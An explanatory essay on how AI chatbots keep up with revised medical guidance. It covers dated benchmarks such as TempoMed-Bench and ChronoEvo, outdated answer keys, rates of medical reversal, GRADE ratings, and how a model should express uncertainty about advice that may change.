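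If that happens, the standard for chatbots will rise too, because reviewers will judge them by what an ordinary competent doctor who uses AI to keep up would have known.

### Whether a warning about the cutoff is enough

A company might reply that it tells users when its model's knowledge ends, and that checking for anything newer is up to them. This reply has some merit. A textbook has a publication date, and nobody blames the publisher for leaving out later discoveries. The warning is also honest and takes only a few seconds to read.

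But readers can usually see that a textbook is old, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time, usually in the present tense. The date in the warning may also be wrong if it comes from the model itself. For example, gpt-oss-120b gives the wrong year for its own cutoff.

A general warning also gives people very little to act on. Suppose one answer in 100 is out of date because guidance has changed since the cutoff, and checking an answer takes ten minutes. A user who checked every answer would need almost 17 hours, on average, to find one that was outdated. Most people would sensibly stop checking. The company could look for changes once for everyone, and the EU rule on missing updates reflects a similar view of who should do this work.

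English law gives such notices limited effect. A business cannot use one to escape liability to a consumer for death or injury that its negligence causes. A clear warning can still affect whether a court finds that it was reasonable to rely on the answer.

A specific warning is much more useful. Llama 3.1 could have told the safety officer that its information on European lead limits ended in 2023, that the EU was then considering a limit of 15 micrograms, and that the current figure would be on the website of the EU's workplace safety agency. The officer could then have checked the figure in a minute. A warning like this may be all anyone can fairly ask of a model running on a laptop in a clinic with no internet connection.

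If the model can search, warning that the limit may have changed is a poor substitute for looking it up. The safety officer asked because he did not know the limit, and the warning leaves him to find it himself.

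## How well AI models keep up with revised medical guidance

Most medical tests for AI models have a single undated answer key, which reflects the consensus of the year it was written. A model that has learned of a later revision can therefore be marked wrong for a correct answer. Researchers have recently built tests that record dates. On these tests, models do fairly well on current guidance but badly on earlier guidance, and they often miss part of a revision even when given the new text.

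### Answer keys that have gone out of date

*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked five popular tests of general knowledge. One of them, from 2023, gives China as the world's most populous country, although the answer is now India. For questions whose answers can change, the researchers compared the answer keys with current answers they found online. In July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the keys' answers to these questions no longer matched. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of these questions.

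The true figures are probably lower, because about one in ten of the looked-up answers failed human review. The 64% is for a set of yes-or-no questions, where even two unrelated sets of answers would disagree only about half the time.

Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, examined MedGUIDE, a test based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. They found that only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions still matched the current guidelines, compared with 92.2% of its liver cancer questions. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on recent guideline changes. They also tested it on SEER-Bench, their own set of 1,992 cases about how far a cancer has spread, which has an up-to-date answer key.

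| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, lung cancer (key mostly outdated) | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| SEER-Bench, lung cancer (key current) | 44.8% | 58.4% |
| MedGUIDE, liver cancer (key mostly current) | 63.1% | 82.1% |

A developer who had only the outdated answer key for lung cancer would have concluded that the training had failed, and might have discarded the better model.

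A high score on an outdated answer key can also mislead. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the MedGUIDE lung cancer questions. If only 43.8% of the key's answers are still current, the model must have given outdated answers to at least 41% of the questions. It may have learned the older guidelines well, or its training data may have included the test.

Some test questions were faulty from the start and need to be corrected, not just labelled with a date as an outdated answer would be. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) describes a question about the nerve used in chewing whose answer key named the ninth cranial nerve instead of the fifth. For *Medmarks* (2026), a doctor reviewed questions from four common medical tests and found some that nobody could answer, including one that refers to a missing summary.

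Most current health tests still don't date their answer keys. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, observe that even recent tests such as HealthBench and MedHELM mostly treat medical knowledge as static. SEER-Bench is an exception. Its answer key is based on a particular release of American cancer registry data, so users will be able to tell how old the key is as it ages.

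### How TempoMed-Bench works

Guan and colleagues built a test, TempoMed-Bench, from changes between successive versions of real guidelines. They began with about 23,000 apparent guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They used a language model to discard those not issued by a professional society and to link the rest to earlier versions from the same society on the same topic. This produced 3,411 guideline histories.

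Where the full text of both versions of a guideline was available, a language model listed the recommendations that had changed. Another model kept only the pairs that concerned the same disease, patients and decision, which left 721 changes. For each change, a language model wrote an exam-style question that named the guideline and its year. Of the five options, one follows the new guideline, one follows the old guideline, two are plausible but follow neither, and the last is "I do not know".

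One question asks how a doctor should assess a 45-year-old Korean woman for obesity. She has a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver. The question has two versions, which are identical except for the year. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline, she is not obese, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, according to the answer key, the doctor should take her waist into account and diagnose obesity.

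### Current and superseded guidelines

When the question named the newest guideline, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each chose the right option about 71% of the time. GPT-4.1 chose the outdated option 17% of the time, and GPT-5 chose it 15% of the time. The other twelve models were right between 45% and 60% of the time. GPT-4o was lowest at 45%, but it answered "I do not know" to 37% of the questions and chose the outdated option only 8% of the time, less than any other model. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outdated advice might reasonably prefer GPT-4o.

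Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text. Scores did drop abruptly on the news questions that Pęzik and colleagues used to measure cutoffs. One likely reason for the difference is that new guidelines often follow already published trials, while news events can be impossible to foresee. A model trained on text up to 2016 could have worked out much of the 2017 peanut guideline from the LEAP trial.

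When the question named the older guideline, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as when it named the newer one. On the 721 original questions, excluding the reordered versions that count towards the 71%, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 79.7% with the newer guideline to 37.7% with the older one. GPT-4.1's fell from 78.1% to 27.4%, hardly better than choosing at random among the four medical options.

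Guan and colleagues suspect that models forget old guidance during training. But a model might also choose the newer option because it sounds like better medicine. In a question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the option based on the 2023 guideline includes automatic alerts, a formal risk analysis and regular updates, while the older option is a basic electronic checklist. Many people who had read neither guideline would choose the newer option. Questions like this make models look better informed about new guidance and worse informed about old guidance than they are.

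Whatever the cause, these results suggest that using a model to review old advice is risky. A model asked whether an answer followed the 2022 Korean guideline might apply the 2024 one and mark a correct answer wrong.

In a stricter test, the researchers asked five models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations under the guideline in force that year. Ideally, a model would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the changes, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and the three smaller models for none.

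This test probably exaggerates the problem. It requires 54 consistent answers, and a model that got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right only about a third of the time. The ideal pattern also requires the model to endorse the old recommendation in every year before the revision, including years before the old guideline existed.

### What search tools added

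The researchers also gave two models access to biomedical search tools, using either a collection called ToolUniverse or a research agent called Biomni.

| System | Current guideline | Superseded guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
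| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

Search helped more with superseded guidelines than with current ones, but even the best combination got only about half of the superseded ones right. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts among the documents that the tools return. In their example, a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare stomach and bowel tumour, the system found the right guideline but still answered wrongly. But the tool returned only that guideline's abstract, which doesn't mention follow-up, so the model may never have received the recommendation. If so, a tool that opened the full guideline would help more than one that returned fewer documents.

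### Following a revision with the new text in hand

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests how models update recommendations when they don't have to search for the new guidance. In its test, ChronoEvo, the model receives the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and must write the updated recommendation. ChronoEvo starts from the same 3,411 guideline histories but keeps only updates in which the later document clearly replaces the earlier one. It contains 1,709 changed recommendations of 12 kinds, including additions, removals, replacements, new doses and changes to the group of patients covered.

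GPT-5 graded each reply in three ways. A reply shows recognition if it reflects the direction of the change. It is clinically correct if it is consistent with the new recommendation. It fully incorporates the change if it includes every clinically important part, such as the right patients, dose and threshold, and how strongly the guideline recommends the treatment.

A change in Spanish guidance on rectal cancer, an example from Guan and colleagues, illustrates the difference. When treatment before surgery seems to have removed the tumour completely, doctors can monitor the patient instead of operating, an approach called watch-and-wait. In 2021, three Spanish cancer groups said they could not formally recommend this, and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. In 2025, they said doctors should present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete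 response, because its results were comparable to those of surgery. The replies below are invented.

| Reply | Recognition | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve watch-and-wait for clinical trials. | No | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait is now an option after initial treatment. | Yes | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait may suit some patients with a well-documented complete response. | Yes | Probably | No |
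| Present watch-and-wait as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response after initial treatment. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second reply is the most dangerous, because it sounds current but could lead someone who still has a tumour to go without surgery. The third identifies the right patients but doesn't say that doctors should tell them about the option.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models tested, recognized 98.0% of the revisions. With the new evidence provided, its replies were clinically correct for 91.6% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9%. The eleven open models recognized 87% to 94% of the revisions and fully incorporated 51% to 68%.

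In a closer examination of Qwen3-4B's errors, Zeng and colleagues found that the model repeated old advice most often when a revision adjusted an existing recommendation. Old advice appeared in 10.7% of replies when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.6% when the recommendation covered more patients than before and 9.2% when it covered fewer. The figure was 3.0% for entirely new recommendations, which usually leave little old advice to repeat.

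However, lingering advice explains only a small part of the shortfall. It appeared in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's replies overall, while 41.5% failed to incorporate the revision fully. Many replies left out a condition or got the strength of the recommendation wrong. When the researchers told the model to prioritize the new evidence, lingering advice fell to 4.3% and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, which could be due to chance.

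The test may explain some of the missing detail. The instructions were to give a direct and concise recommendation, which discourages a model from mentioning every condition. The grader also compared each reply with a full recommendation that the model had not seen. If the supporting passages left out one of its details, the model could not have learned that detail from them.

Still, the omissions often mattered. Two surgeons checked 300 replies and found that 144 did not fully incorporate the revision. Of these, 61 were clinically incorrect and 83 were incomplete but acceptable. A benchmark that gives one mark for "correct" would hide this difference, as would one that requires every detail.

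### Reviews that changed their verdicts

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested AI models' knowledge of the medical evidence instead of the guidelines. They used systematic reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question. The reviews were published between 2000 and January 2024 by Cochrane, an international organization that updates many of its reviews as new studies appear. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review into a question and label its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".

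The full dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. A second dataset, MedChangeQA, covers the 512 topics on which Cochrane's verdict had changed, out of 1,535 it had reviewed more than once. The most common change was from too little evidence to a definite answer, but some verdicts went the other way. For example, a 2014 review strongly supported giving probiotics to very premature babies to prevent a serious bowel disease, but the 2023 version called for more large, high-quality trials.

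The eight models gave the older verdict on 32% to 41% of the 512 questions, which Vladika and colleagues see as evidence that all of them rely on outdated knowledge. But random guessing among the three possible verdicts would match the older one a third of the time. Models can also favour one verdict regardless of the question. An earlier paper, *MedREQAL* (Vladika, Schneider and Matthes, 2024), found that GPT-4 answered "supported" to 1,835 of 2,786 questions, although this was the right answer to only 543. A model that favours "supported" will often match the older verdict when that verdict was favourable, whether or not it learned the review's findings in training.

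The full dataset provides stronger evidence that models know older research better. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Older reviews also appear more often than newer ones in OLMo 2's public training data. When the researchers searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and gave the models the abstract of the first result, scores on the changed questions rose by 3 to 16 points out of 100.

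### Out of date or already wrong

An answer can disagree with current knowledge without being outdated. One question in MedChangeQA is whether people with sickle cell disease in malarial areas benefit from routinely taking drugs to prevent malaria. The 2006 review found very little direct evidence either way, and the 2019 review found the drugs beneficial. Llama 3.3 answered "refuted", which matched neither review. Mistral's answer about probiotics, by contrast, cited the 2014 Cochrane review and repeated its conclusion.

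*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sort such errors. It uses 3,511 questions about who held a position or owned a company in a given year, because Wikidata, a public database, records when one holder replaced another. Suppose a model's training data ended in 2022, and a team's coach was Ana until 2020, Ben until 2023 and Carla after that. If the model answers "Ben" to a question about 2026, the answer is out of date. "Ana" was already wrong at the model's cutoff, and the name of someone who never coached the team may be invented.

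Llama 3.1 gave 489 wrong answers about facts that had changed after its cutoff. Of these, 81 named the person or company that was correct at the cutoff, 76 named an earlier holder, and 332 matched nobody on record. Across the six models tested, between 7% and 21% of such wrong answers had been right at the cutoff. A reviewer who excused every error about a fact that had changed since the cutoff would therefore mostly excuse answers that were never right or were already out of date by then.

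These were small models, and some of the unmatched answers may reflect gaps in the database. The share could be very different for a leading model answering medical questions. But the method lets a reviewer judge errors fairly, because a model's training cutoff can explain why it missed a later change but not why it was wrong about earlier information.

Suppose that in October 2026 a chatbot without search tells a Spanish patient that watch-and-wait is only for clinical trials and specially selected patients. If its training data ended in June 2024, the answer matched Spanish guidance at the cutoff. The revision came too late to be in the training data, though the company could have given the chatbot a search tool. If the data ended in June 2026, the guidance had already changed, and the developer should find out why the model still gave the old version. If the chatbot instead says that watch-and-wait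 is never acceptable, its answer matches neither version, and newer data alone may not fix it. A patient who received the first answer in 2023 got an accurate account of Spanish guidance at the time. An answer key that uses the 2025 guideline and ignores dates would mark all four answers wrong.

Sorting errors afterwards doesn't help the patient, so Elbadry and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's cutoff, using the numbers the model computes while answering. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, the classifier rated the changed one as more likely to have changed 80% to 93% of the time. Measures based on the model's confidence did little better than chance. When the researchers could look up only a fifth of the answers, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for picking the answers where the model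 seemed least certain. A chatbot that searches only when it is unsure will therefore miss many outdated answers. Nobody seems to have tried the classifier on medical guidance yet.

### Older models and AI-written tests

Most of the models in these studies have newer versions. Vladika and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and two biomedical models. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI has since replaced all three GPT models.

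ChronoEvo is more recent and includes GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, as well as open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. But Sol already has a successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, which *MedGuideX* (2026) used as a grader. None of the three studies tested Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Today's leading models may well do better than these results suggest, although Sol fully incorporated only 2 percentage points more of the revisions than Luna did.

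The tests also depend heavily on AI, which may have introduced errors. The Korean obesity question, for example, may have the wrong answer key. The 2024 guideline requires evidence of excess fat "in addition to BMI", which could mean that a patient needs both a high BMI and a large waist. A woman with a BMI of 24.2 would then still not be obese. Human checks of *Facts Fade Fast* found that 92% of a sample of its labels were correct, and two people corrected all the labels in the set of 512 changed verdicts by hand.

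For ChronoEvo, GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the replies, so it could have repeated a misreading at every stage. It accepted 57.3% of the surgeons' sample as fully incorporating the revision, and the surgeons accepted 52.0%. GPT-5 also graded three newer models from its own developer, and AI graders have biases. Zeng and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and full incorporation when they repeated the grading with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they regraded only Qwen3-4B's replies.

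TempoMed-Bench and ChronoEvo also share a source, so they are not independent checks on each other. Both leave out guidelines whose full text is not freely available.

### What a dated answer key should record

A benchmark builder could avoid many of these problems by recording more than the right answer. For each question, the key should include:

- the patients and country it applies to, since the same advice may be right for one baby and wrong for another
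- every accepted answer, with the dates on which it came into force and lapsed, to the day if possible
- the body that issued each answer, the exact passage, and any different advice from other recognized bodies at the time
- the main studies available and their publication dates, separately from the guidance
- the details that a complete answer must contain, and the omissions that would make it unsafe
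- the reason for each change, including whether it followed new evidence or corrected an error in the key
- who last checked the entry, and when

Here is part of an entry for American advice on peanuts for a baby with severe eczema, an allergic older brother and no sign of a peanut allergy.

| In force from | Accepted guidance | Main evidence by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Avoid peanuts until age three | Indirect studies |
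| January 2008 | No proven benefit from delay, but no advice to start early | The British and Israeli comparison (November 2008) and the LEAP trial (February 2015) |
| August 2015 | Introduce peanut between four and eleven months | LEAP |
| January 2017 | Introduce peanut as early as four to six months, with allergy testing strongly considered first | LEAP |

Listing guidance and evidence in separate columns of the answer key lets a reviewer mark an answer against each. This matters for answers from, say, April 2015, when guidance did not yet reflect LEAP. With only one column, the reviewer would have to mark either the official advice or early feeding as wrong.

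Test builders should also ask each question for at least two dates. A model that always gives the newest answer would do well on a test of current guidance but fail when asked what a doctor should have said in 2005.

Even an answer key with dated entries needs updating, and some subjects need more updating than others, as the lung and liver cancer questions show. If an entry was last checked in March 2026, a reviewer can use it to mark answers given up to then, but should check the guidance again before marking an answer from that November.

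## How confident an AI should sound about guidance that may change

A reviewer can use a dated answer key to check what a chatbot recommended. But the chatbot also conveys how much the user should rely on the recommendation, and it can get that wrong even when the recommendation is right. "Guidance may change" is true of almost everything in medicine, so the phrase alone does not help anyone decide what to do.

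### Three different uncertainties

Suppose a panel recommends a drug, and a patient asks a chatbot whether to take it. The chatbot could estimate the probability that the advice is right, meaning that the drug is better for this patient than the alternatives. It could also estimate the probability that the panel will revise its guidance within, say, five years. The stability of the first estimate is separate from both, and depends on how far new evidence is likely to move it.

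A panel that reissues its guideline every two years may be almost certain to change something, such as a dose or the group of patients covered, even though its main advice is 95% likely to be right. Guidance on a rare disease might be only 60% likely to be right and still last for decades, because nobody is planning a trial to test it.

Two pieces of advice can also be equally likely to be right while one is much more likely to change. Large trials might show that four in five patients do better on a drug, with no way to tell in advance which ones. The chatbot should then be 80% sure that the drug suits the next patient, and another large trial would hardly change that. Suppose instead that the drug is better either for all such patients or for none, and that the evidence is a few small studies. The chatbot might again be 80% sure, but once the results of a large trial come out next year,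 it will probably be either much surer or much less sure.

### Why possible change is no reason to lean the other way

Imagine 100 recommendations supported only by small studies, of which 80 are right. Researchers then run a large trial of each. The results are favourable for 75 of the 80 right ones, and unfavourable for the other five and for all 20 wrong ones.

| Trial result | Chance of this result | Probability that the advice is right afterwards | Product |
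|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unfavourable | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.80 |

Later trials separate a chatbot's supported recommendations from its unsupported ones, but don't change how many are right. The average of the later probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must therefore equal today's probability. If A is the claim that the advice is right and e is a possible trial result, then P(A) = Σ P(e) × P(A | e). A chatbot that is 80% sure today but expects to be 70% sure on average next year is contradicting itself. If it has good reason to expect 70%, it should say 70% now.

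If a chatbot is 80% confident in some guidance, that 80% already includes the one-in-four chance that its confidence will later fall to 20%. The historical record of reversals should also help set the 80%. A chatbot that then lowers its confidence again because "this may change" or because past guidance was reversed counts the same doubt twice.

Suppose the right choice is worth 10 to the patient and the wrong choice is worth −10. If she has to decide today, following the advice has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and doing the opposite has an expected value of −6. She should follow the advice, however unstable the 80% is.

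If she can wait for the trial, it matters how stable the 80% is. After a favourable result she would follow the advice and gain 10. After an unfavourable one she would do the opposite, with an expected value of 6. Waiting is therefore worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, which is 3 more than deciding now, so waiting is better if the harm from the delay is less than 3. If the 80% comes from large trials and is unlikely to change, waiting gains her nothing. For the same reason, unstable evidence can be a reason to choose a treatment she can stop over an operation she can't undo.

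This rule applies to the chatbot's own probabilities, not to official guidance, which can move in a predictable direction. In April 2015, anyone who had read the LEAP trial could see that American peanut guidance would probably soon favour early feeding. A chatbot that could predict this change should already have been confident that early feeding worked for high-risk babies. This fits Anthropic's constitution, under which Claude should base its confidence on evidence even where official bodies disagree.

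### How often guidance changes

To estimate how likely guidance is to be revised, a chatbot could start from how often past guidance changed. But published figures range from about 4% to 40%, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) found it no better than a lesser alternative, 138 (38.0%) found it better, and 79 were inconclusive. These 146 reversals were only 11% of the journal's 1,344 articles on medical practices, because most of those articles tested something new.

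Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, counted 396 reversals of established medical practices. That is 13% of all 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices, or 24% of the 1,644 that tested established ones. They counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or people used it outside trials, so their list includes activity trackers for weight loss. Over two years, dieters with trackers lost 3.5 kg, compared with 5.9 kg for dieters without them. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals. The rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

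Cancer journals had a lower rate of reversals from 2009 to 2018. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

These percentages don't measure how often typical medical advice is wrong. Researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they doubt than of settled ones, such as surgeons washing their hands, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. On the other hand, some practices haven't been tested because everyone assumed they worked, and these may be worse than average. Taking 40% as the rate for all guidance would probably still make a chatbot far too doubtful.

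Tracking every recommendation in a set of guidelines avoids this problem. Mark Neuman and colleagues did this for American heart guidelines (Medical Xpress, *Study examines variation in cardiology practice guidelines over time*, 2014). They checked whether recommendations of the strongest class, which tell doctors to give a treatment or carry out a procedure, remained in the next version of each guideline. About 80% did. According to NEJM, the panels had downgraded or reversed 9.2% of the 619 recommendations, but only 3.8% of those supported by several trials. The other recommendations that were not kept did not appear in the new version at all. Recommendations based on expert opinion were the most likely to be downgraded, reversed or omitted.

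For *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007), Kaveh Shojania and colleagues examined how long it took for new evidence to become important enough to justify updating 100 systematic reviews. The median was 5.5 years, according to Trip Database's figures. For 7% of the reviews, such evidence already existed on the day of publication, and for 23% it appeared within two years. Reviews of heart disease went out of date about three times as fast as others.

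Updating a systematic review usually doesn't change its conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed Cochrane reviews from 2010 until June 2017. Of the 204 updated reviews that pooled results for their main outcome, eight changed their conclusion. Earlier studies cited in *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* put the share at 3% to 9%. Some of this stability comes from a lack of new research, since 111 of the 204 updates added no new trials to the main analysis.

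| What researchers counted | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Articles testing established practices, one journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 40% reversed |
| Trials of established practices, three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 24% reversed |
| Trials of established practices, cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 13% reversed |
| Strong heart recommendations, at the next revision | 619 | 9% downgraded or reversed |
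| Updated Cochrane reviews with pooled results, 2010–2017 | 204 | 4% changed conclusion |

Vladika and colleagues found a much higher figure, a third of the topics that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. But the reviews they studied covered more than two decades, and the most common change filled a gap without contradicting earlier advice.

The heart guidelines suggest that a strong recommendation backed by several trials has roughly a one in 26 chance of being downgraded or reversed in the next version. This is only a starting point, because guidance in other fields may change faster or slower. A chatbot should also look for specific warning signs, such as a large trial with results due soon.

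### What GRADE ratings can predict

Many guideline panels already rate their evidence and publish the ratings, which a chatbot could pass on. The most widely used system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, disagree with each other, tested different patients or treatments from those in question, or leave a wide margin of error, or if some results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect or a larger effect at higher doses.

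In 2004, the group that developed GRADE defined high certainty as meaning that further research was "very unlikely to change our confidence in the estimate of effect". Low certainty meant that further research was very likely to have an important impact on that confidence and likely to change the estimate. The group changed the definition in 2011, and high certainty now means that reviewers are very confident that the real effect is close to the estimate.

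The two definitions can give different answers. The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs is based on observational studies, but it is very stable because nobody is likely to run a trial in which some babies sleep face down. A single good trial can justify moderate confidence in advice that may soon change because the results of three larger trials are about to be published.

In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016), Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether the ratings predict stability. They started from Cochrane results with high-certainty ratings and prepared 160 documents presenting evidence of varying quality on the same questions. Professional reviewers graded each document using an American version of GRADE. The researchers then checked whether each document's estimate agreed with the high-certainty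 result.

Estimates with high grades held up less often than users of such grades expected, and estimates with low grades held up more often than they expected. Given one estimate that held up and one that did not, someone relying on the grades would pick the right one only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The margin of error was wide enough that the grades might have had no predictive value.

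The test used only questions that eventually produced high-certainty evidence, and early estimates may be more reliable on those than on questions that remain open. It also measured changes in the size of an effect, which often don't change the recommendation. The heart guidelines better show how long recommendations last, and those backed by several trials did survive more often. But a chatbot should not translate "low certainty" into "experts will probably reverse this". A low rating is a good reason to tell the user that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't reliably predict what the next study will find.

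### Warning people before the advice changes

Public health agencies have often worried that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. Experiments during the pandemic suggest that it sometimes does, but that sounding certain can reduce trust more if the advice later changes.

Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) tested this with 328 British adults in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants read a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, in a version that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. All then read information that conflicted with the announcement. Trust in the government and willingness to have the vaccine each fell further among those who had read the certain version, by a modest 0.34 standard deviations.

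For *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans about scientific projections of the COVID-19 pandemic. Emphasizing uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, and playing it down could raise support for policies based on the science. But when the projections later changed, that gain could shrink and trust could fall.

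How an adviser expresses uncertainty also matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range barely reduced trust, while saying in words that a figure was uncertain reduced it slightly more.

The participants were judging governments, scientists and news reports. They might react differently to a chatbot, which most of them would consult again the next day about something else. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after a single message, whereas medical advice may change seven years after it is given. By then a parent may remember "no peanuts" but not the caveat that followed.

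A chatbot should mention uncertainty because it exists and bears on what the user should do, not to win trust. It could win trust by sounding certain about advice that probably won't change before the conversation ends, and most users would never find out that the certainty was unjustified. Batteux's result suggests that being honest about uncertainty damages trust less in the long run than agencies fear.

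### How well models' words match their accuracy

A warning is useful only if the chatbot gives it when the answer is doubtful. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models seldom expressed doubt on their own, even when their answers were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The human ratings that developers use in training may be part of the cause, because raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty.

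In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Gal Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether models sound less confident when their answers are inconsistent. A model that gives different answers each time it receives the same question should hedge them. The models usually stated such answers flatly, and when the researchers told them to hedge, the hedges were a poor guide to which answers varied.

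People can also trust an answer more because its explanation is longer. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations, and the participants overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made them more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the models' actual accuracy.

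In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI's expressions of doubt affect people's answers to medical questions, using 404 participants and a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

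Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and Damani and colleagues showed that training with a Brier penalty can fix at least part of the problem. But none of these researchers examined how confident a model was that a guideline would last. A model could be perfectly calibrated on whether an answer is correct today and still be unable to predict which answers are about to change.

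### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's current Model Spec, revised in October 2026, treats uncertainty mainly as a matter of honesty. According to Newsroom America's summary, the new text also says models should strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, which seems a good reason to tell a user what would change the advice. Models should also approach questions objectively and not guess at what the user wants to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

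OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) went into more detail than the version that replaced it. Its rule of thumb was that a model should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The greater the doubt and the worse the consequences of an error, the more explicit the model had to be. The document listed outdated information among the causes of doubt and included "If my information is up to date" among its suggested phrases. Models were to use ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them.

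The same document ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but when to hedge depends on how much better each answer is than the next. Suppose the five are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score is 4p − 2 for a confident answer and 2p − 1 for a hedged one, so it does better by sounding confident whenever p is above 0.5. If a confident wrong answer is worth −10 instead of −2, the model should hedge unless p is above 0.9. The harsher penalty is appropriate for a question about drug doses, but probably not for one about a film's release date.

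OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in October, so the advice against percentages should not be taken as current policy. Dropping that advice would improve medical answers. Van der Bles's results suggest that stating uncertainty as a number reduces trust only slightly, and "about one chance in ten" is much harder to misread than "it might be".

### The cost of hedging everything

Ending every medical answer with a warning that guidance can change doesn't help users tell well-tested advice from a panel's best guess. A developer might add the warning to be safe, and it would always be true, but people soon stop reading a sentence they see in every answer.

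Some people would also act on a vague warning, which could be worse. If it led 5% of 1,000 families with high-risk babies to delay giving them peanut for a few years, about seven more children would become allergic, based on LEAP's pooled figures. Those 50 families would have made the mistake described earlier of treating "this may change" as a reason to do the opposite.

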